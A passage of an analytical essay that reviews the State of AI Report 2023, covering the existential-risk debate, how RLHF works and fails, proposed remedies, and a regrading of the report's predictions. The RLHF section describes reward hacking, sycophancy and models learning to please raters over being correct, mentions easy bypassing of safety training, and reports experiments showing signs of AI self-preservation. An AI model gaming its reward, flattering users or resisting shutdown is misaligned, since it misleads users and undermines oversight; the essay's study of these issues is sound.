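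On slide 144, Benaich asks whether existential risk has "stolen the spotlight from ethics" and answers that papers on ethics still far outnumber papers on extreme risks, but that safety has taken centre stage. The count of papers depends heavily on the search terms, and publication lags behind events by months or years. It measures what researchers publish, not news coverage, funding or legislators' time. It also can't show that one subject took anything from the other. Suppose that ethics papers rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a year while papers on extreme risk rise from 50 to 200. The share of papers on ethics falls from 95% to 86%, even though their number has grown. To show that extinction risk distracted people from ethics, someone would have to find out what they would have cared about if they had never heard of that risk.

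Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about AI's existential risks makes readers less concerned about the harms it already causes. In three online survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines increased their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

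This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which assumes that each person has a fixed capacity for worry. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect labour conditions to focus on extinction risk even if voters care about both. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of coverage.

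### How RLHF works and where it fails

The rest of the section is mostly technical. Much of it concerns RLHF, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text and has practised on example answers. The developer uses people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual method, the scores *r* of two answers A and B determine how likely a person is to prefer A:

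P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one people prefer. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The first model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

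The reward model thus stands in for human judgement on a huge number of answers that nobody reads. Slide 149 lists the problems that Casper and colleagues (2023), in a survey of RLHF, considered fundamental, meaning that solving them would require a different approach. One is that the reward model is an estimate with errors. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce whatever scores highest, including answers that score well only because of an error. If raters tend to favour confident answers, for example, the language model can raise its score by sounding confident when it is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. Bengio compares it to companies that find loopholes when society tells them to maximise profit within the law.

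More careful rating would help only up to a point, because people cannot reliably judge work they don't understand. They also disagree, and the reward model has to reduce their values to one number.

RLHF can also fail in new situations, even if the scores were accurate during training. A model that has learned to give correct answers will score almost the same as one that has learned to give answers the raters believe are correct, as long as the raters know the subject. The two behave differently once the questions get too hard for the raters, and the developer can't tell from the training scores which one it has.

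Benaich ends the list by saying that power seeking and sycophancy "tend to emerge" in models trained this way. The claim was well supported for sycophancy, because researchers had measured models telling users what they want to hear, but the case for power seeking in 2023 was mainly theoretical. He also reports, on slides 147 and 148, that people could still get around the safety training of leading models fairly easily.

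### The proposed remedies

Slide 150 covers a method that moves human preferences into the first stage of training. Researchers use a reward model to score the sentences in the training text and mark each one as good or bad. The language model learns from both kinds, and developers then prompt it with the "good" mark when they use it. The method reduced undesirable output in small models, and Google used it on a small part of the data for its PaLM 2 model. It still depends on a reward model, so that model's errors remain.

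Slide 151 describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which replaces most human rankings with a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and learns from the revisions. Then an AI, instead of people, compares pairs of answers to supply the preferences for reinforcement learning. Benaich suggests that this may avoid reward hacking by giving the model explicit constraints. That is doubtful because, by his own description, the last step still trains the model against a learned preference score, which it can exploit like any other.

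Slide 152 discusses using AI assistants to help people judge work that is too long or too difficult for them. But people then have to judge the assistant, perhaps with another assistant, and so on. The slide calls this worry "recursive reward modeling" and attributes it to Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI. This is misleading, because Leike and colleagues (2018) had proposed recursive reward modelling as a solution, hoping that each assistant's task would be easier to judge than the one before.

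The best results are on slide 153. OpenAI researchers trained a reward model to check every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. They used 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A model wrote the solutions and people supplied the labels, so Benaich is only partly right to call the dataset synthetic. The reward model picked the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each problem, and scored 78.2% on a sample of a standard mathematics test. A reward model that judged only final answers got 72.4% in the same way, so checking steps added about six points. Mathematics also suits this method, because a competent person can usually tell whether a step is valid.

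The same slide describes a method that searches inside a model for a signal meant to track what the model treats as true. The method looks for a signal that gives "yes" and "no" answers to the same question probabilities that add up to one. A model can be consistently wrong, though, so a signal that passes this test may not match the facts.

### How the debate moved after 2023

The 2024 edition described a "vibe-shift from safety to acceleration". Benaich's explanation was that companies that had warned of extinction now had products to sell. That may well explain the change in tone, but it doesn't show that the arguments behind the warnings were wrong. Campaigners also continued their work. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. It lists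 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

The Future of Life Institute also lists a Pro-Human AI Declaration from March 2026, which opposes replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" made much the same complaint about concentrated power in 2023, so the two groups' concerns overlap more than their dispute over the pause letter suggested.

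Newer evidence also bears on the sub-goal argument. Landymore's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* reports that Bengio has since said leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. This is relevant to Andreessen's claim that software has no drive to survive, and partly answers his demand for a testable hypothesis, because researchers can look for such behaviour.

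But signs of self-preservation in an experiment don't show that a system would seek control in the outside world, and they can't establish how likely extinction is, so Chollet's central claim remains open. Pineau's objection to infinite costs doesn't depend on such results because it is about how to make decisions.

Such experiments are also irrelevant to the harms that "Stochastic Parrots" lists. Even if a model did exactly what its developers wanted, the company behind it could underpay the people who label its data, use writers' work without permission and gather enormous power.

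## How to grade its predictions

The last part of the deck more easily meets Marc Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. Benaich lists ten predictions for the next twelve months on slide 157 and grades the previous year's nine on slide 10. He marks each of the nine yes, partial or no and gives a sentence of evidence, so readers can grade them themselves.

Graders should settle the terms of a prediction before looking at what happened. They should take the wording from the edition that made the prediction, because the next edition may reword it. The deadline for the 2023 predictions is 12 October 2024, a year after publication. Graders should also decide who has to act, what they have to do and how large the result must be for the prediction to count as correct. Events from before the prediction can't count.

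The State of AI Report's page on its own accuracy defines a partial as "directionally right but failed a specific condition", for example when the predicted trend happened but at a different company. The strict hit rate counts only full yeses, while the half-credit rate also counts each partial as half a yes.

### The nine predictions from 2022

Benaich gave the 2022 predictions five yeses, one partial and three noes. That is a hit rate of 5/9 (56%), or 5.5/9 (61%) if the partial counts as half. Perrigo reported in TIME that five of the nine had proved accurate. The predictions' original wording is on slide 108 of State of AI Report (2022), and a stricter reading of it changes four grades.

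| Prediction made in October 2022 | Benaich's grade | Regrade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind trains a model ten times larger than Gato, its general-purpose agent | No | No |
| Nvidia announces a strategic relationship with a lab pursuing human-level AI | Partial | Yes |
| A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as Chinchilla | Yes | Partial |
| Audio tools attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023 | Yes | Partial |
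| Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft invests over $1 billion in such a lab or an open-source AI company | Yes | Yes |
| A well-known chip start-up closes or sells for under half its last valuation | No | No |
| An elected politician backs regulating AI labs like biosafety labs | No | No |
| Over $100 million goes to dedicated alignment organisations | Yes | Yes, just |
| A major site for user-generated content makes a deal with an AI start-up over training data | Yes | Partial |

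DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Benaich compares this with the 13 trillion rumoured for GPT-4, which is 9.3 times as many, not the predicted ten. The only confirmed figure he offers is Llama 2's 2 trillion, which is 1.4 times Chinchilla's. The prediction also said that the new model would prove the value of adding data over adding parameters, but outsiders couldn't judge this from GPT-4 because they didn't know its size.

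As evidence for the audio prediction, Benaich cites over a million users each for ElevenLabs, in which Air Street has a stake, and Resemble.ai. Both numbers come from the companies themselves and count all users, while the prediction was about developers. If one user in ten was a developer, the prediction came true, but he gives no evidence for that share.

The alignment grade depends on whether Anthropic, which sells a chatbot, is a "dedicated" alignment organisation. The 2022 deck is inconsistent on this. Slide 106 calls another company, Conjecture, the first well-funded start-up "purely focusing on AGI alignment", although Anthropic already existed, but a footnote on slide 99 counts money raised by Anthropic as safety funding. That classification was made before the result was known, so the yes can stand. State of AI Report's later *The Calls We Got Right* cites $450 million that Anthropic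 raised in May 2023, which is better evidence than the "up to $4B" on slide 10 of the 2023 deck, because that figure is a ceiling.

Shutterstock licensed its images, videos and music to OpenAI for six years, so the prediction was right about the trend. But the prediction gave Reddit as its example, and Shutterstock is a different kind of company, a commercial picture library that sells its contributors' work.

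Benaich graded his Nvidia prediction too harshly. He gave it a partial because Nvidia had invested in several labs "instead of one relationship", but the prediction doesn't limit it to one. With these changes, the 2022 predictions have three yeses, three partials and three noes, for a strict hit rate of 33% and a half-credit rate of 50%.

### The ten predictions from 2023

A year later, Benaich graded the 2023 predictions on slide 10 of the next deck. He gave five yeses, two partials and three noes, which is 50% if partials count as misses and 60% if they get half credit.

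| Prediction made in October 2023 | Grade in 2024 | Evidence given in 2024 | Regrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | Yes | Seen in Netflix and HBO productions, "largely badly" | Yes |
| Someone investigates a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial | "Not yet, but there's still time" | No |
| Self-improving agents beat the best results in a complex environment | No | Not yet, despite promising work | No |
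| The market for technology listings recovers, with at least one major AI listing | Partial | Chip company Cerebras has filed to list | Partial |
| A group spends over $1 billion training one model | No | "Not quite yet" | No |
| US or UK competition regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Yes | Both are investigating | Yes |
| Global AI governance makes limited progress beyond voluntary commitments | Yes | The commitments from two summits are voluntary | Yes |
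| Financial institutions launch GPU debt funds to replace venture capital | No | Nobody has yet taken "the debt route" | Partial |
| An AI-generated song enters the Billboard Hot 100 top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | Yes | "Heart on My Sleeve", and a song that reached number 27 in Germany | No |
| A large AI company acquires an inference-focused chip company | Yes | Sam Altman is raising money to do this, and large companies build their own chips | No |

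The regrade gives three yeses, two partials and five noes. This lowers the hit rate from 50% to 30% if only yeses count, and from 60% to 40% if partials get half credit.

### The chip company

In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company such as OpenAI would buy a company that makes chips for inference, which is the work a trained model does when it answers users. In the 2024 deck, the prediction reads "acquires or builds" instead of "acquires". The new version could hardly fail, since Google was already making its own AI chips in 2023.

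On the accuracy page, the authors promise never to edit a prediction after publication. But *AI predictions for 2027*, State of AI Report's list of every graded forecast, prints an altered prediction as if it were the original, though a note beside it says the 2024 deck "broadened" the wording. Keeping the original thresholds matters because it stops anyone from substituting "a broader claim that is easier to satisfy after the fact", according to the web page for *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024).

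Altman's fundraising doesn't count under the original wording, because he hadn't bought anything. The Japanese group SoftBank was a better candidate, since it bought the British chip company Graphcore in July 2024. But SoftBank was mainly an investor, and Graphcore's chips were for training as well as inference. A lenient grader could give partial credit, which would raise the half-credit rate to 45%.

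The closest later match came in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, an inference chip company, and hired its chief executive, but did not formally acquire the company. The Graphcore sale, reportedly for well under half the company's last valuation, also fulfilled the 2022 prediction about a struggling chip start-up, about nine months late.

### The song

The song prediction has the most clearly wrong grade. Benaich said in 2024 that "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, had already met the test. But an anonymous producer released it on 4 April 2023, six months before Benaich made the prediction. It had about 600,000 plays on Spotify before streaming services began removing it on 17 April, according to Guinness World Records' *Most streamed AI-generated music track*. It never entered the Hot 100, let alone the top ten.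 Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) identifies a different song, from more than three years later, as the first AI-generated hit on that chart.

The German song was "Verknallt in einen Talahon", a parody its producer made with the AI tool Udio. According to Guinness World Records' *First fully AI-generated track to enter a national music chart*, it entered the German singles chart at number 48 on 15 August 2024, fell to 83 a week later and then dropped out. Benaich's number 27 probably comes from a daily streaming list, since he also says the song spent "several days in the Top 50". Neither position is on a chart that the prediction named.

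AI songs have since come closer. Heise online's *Walk My Walk* reported that in late 2025 "Walk My Walk" led Billboard's ranking of country songs by digital sales, making it the first AI song to top any Billboard list. Download charts are much easier to top than the Hot 100, which also counts streaming and radio. Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*, described a song that led Spotify's Swedish rankings but was ineligible for the country's official chart.

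"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached number 58 on the Hot 100 by early August 2026. According to *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (Catlin, 2026), he denied for months that he had used AI, then admitted it. The song was still far from the top ten almost two years after the prediction's deadline.

### The election and the GPU lenders

Benaich graded the election prediction a partial because there was still time. But he gave a no to the predictions about self-improving agents ("not yet") and a billion-dollar training run ("not quite yet") for similar reasons. The vote was still four weeks away, so he could have left the election prediction open. Two years after the election, the scorecard still shows a partial with the words "there's still time".

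The "no" for GPU debt is too harsh. Benaich wrote in 2024 that he had yet to see anyone take the debt route, although his 2023 deck covered CoreWeave's $2.3 billion loan. That loan came too early to count, but in May 2024, well before the deadline, Blackstone and other institutional lenders agreed to lend CoreWeave another $7.5 billion to buy computing equipment. The grade should be only a partial because the prediction specified new funds for the purpose, and these lenders mostly used funds they already had.

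### The other six

The yes for the visual effects prediction is probably right, because a single production would be enough, but Benaich names no film or series. By 2026 people were making whole films with AI. State of AI Report says that the audience at one competition voted for an AI short called *Thanksgiving Day*, and that the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash.

The prediction about agents is hard to grade because it doesn't specify which environment or what margin would count. In their 2026 grades, the authors marked a related forecast about scientific discovery as partially correct. Several groups had reported discoveries by AI agents, but experts disagreed about their importance.

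By October 2024, Cerebras had filed to list its shares but had not yet gone public. CoreWeave went public in March 2025, a major AI listing that came about five months after the deadline.

Whether the prediction of a billion-dollar training run came true depends on what counts as spending. Benaich's 2024 deck says Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $480 million to buy. Renting them for 60 days at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $46 million, about a tenth as much. The prediction doesn't specify whether to count the purchase price or the rental cost. The accuracy page says the prediction was later "overtaken by events", which is probably true given how much more computing power the largest companies now have, but the page names no model, cost or date that readers could check.

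The Microsoft prediction came true, if "investigate" has its ordinary meaning. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining the partnership in December 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to hand over information on it and similar deals. In March 2025 the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for a full merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained outright control of OpenAI. That decision doesn't change the grade, because Benaich had predicted only an inquiry.

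The governance prediction was the safest of the ten because "limited progress" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union signed a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI, which someone who had predicted substantial progress could have cited. Benaich doesn't mention the treaty in his evidence, but his grade of "yes" is fair because it wasn't yet in force and many large countries had not signed it.

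Perrigo's preview in TIME listed another cautious prediction, that problems with enforcement and interpretation would stop the EU's AI Act from becoming a widely adopted model for regulation. It is not among the published ten, so Perrigo probably saw a draft. Nobody knew the outcome yet, so removing the prediction didn't unfairly improve the score, but it left one fewer forecast to grade. The following year's report predicted that the Act's early implementation would be softer than expected, which its authors later graded as partly correct.

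### The record since 2018

By late 2026 the State of AI Report had graded 69 of its predictions, marking 33 yes, 13 partial and 23 no. The "accuracy" on its accuracy page counts each partial as half correct, so the yearly table there makes the record look better than counting only the yeses would.

| Edition | Graded | Yes | Partial | No | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
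| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The 2023 edition is therefore about average by the State of AI Report's own grades. Replacing only the 2022 and 2023 grades with the regrades above lowers the overall strict hit rate to 42% and the half-credit rate to 53%.

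Some older "yes" grades also look doubtful. The State of AI Report 2021 predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best score, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. This prediction got a yes for a Google model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The 2021 report also predicted that AI agents would surpass people in large and rich games. That got a yes because two projects made "progress in this direction". Changing the first grade to a no and the second to a partial lowers the overall strict hit rate to 39%.

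The fall to 20% for the 2025 edition may be partly due to stricter grading. In explaining the newer grades, the authors usually name the condition that was missing. One forecast required a retailer to make 5% of its online sales through AI agents and spending on advertising for such agents to reach $5 billion. The authors graded it "no" because they couldn't confirm either figure. The 2022 audio prediction would also have failed by this standard.

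The accuracy page also breaks the first 59 predictions down by topic. With half credit for partly correct predictions, industry scored 75%, research 63%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each. The page concludes that the report is better at predicting technology than deals. That may be right, but the investment score rests on four predictions, and regrading the GPU debt prediction as partly correct would raise it to 50%.

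### Whether the authors' defence works

The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. They publish a reason for every grade and invite readers to disagree.

Safe predictions have raised the hit rate only slightly. At least four of the 69 were forecasts that things would stay roughly as they were: deep learning would keep dominating, self-driving cars would remain mostly in research, governance would make limited progress and nobody would seriously challenge Nvidia. Three were graded yes and one partial. Without these four, the strict hit rate falls from 48% to 46%.

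But the claim that the events were unlikely is hard to test, because the predictions come without probabilities. If each had a 20% chance, about 14 of the 69 should have come true, not 33. Either the forecasters are exceptional, or many of the events were likelier than the authors suggest, or the grading is generous. The regrading partly supports the last explanation, but most of the difference remains.

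If the predictions had probabilities attached, readers could grade them with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who had given the song prediction a 10% chance would have scored 0.01 on it, while one who had given it 90% would have scored 0.81. Unlike a count of the predictions that came true, this method rewards a forecaster for knowing that a bold prediction will probably fail.

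Publishing the reasons is a strength because it makes regrading possible. Regrading lowers six grades here and raises two, so the errors don't all favour the authors. But the authors still choose the evidence, and a reader who trusts the one-line reason for the song can't tell that it is false.

Readers can avoid that problem with the nine predictions still open for 2027 by writing down their own conditions now. This is easy for the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who pays when an AI agent's purchase goes wrong. It is harder for the one that reads, in full, "AGI 2027". The 2023 deck defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as machines that can match and then exceed people at all economically valuable tasks, but gives no way to measure this.
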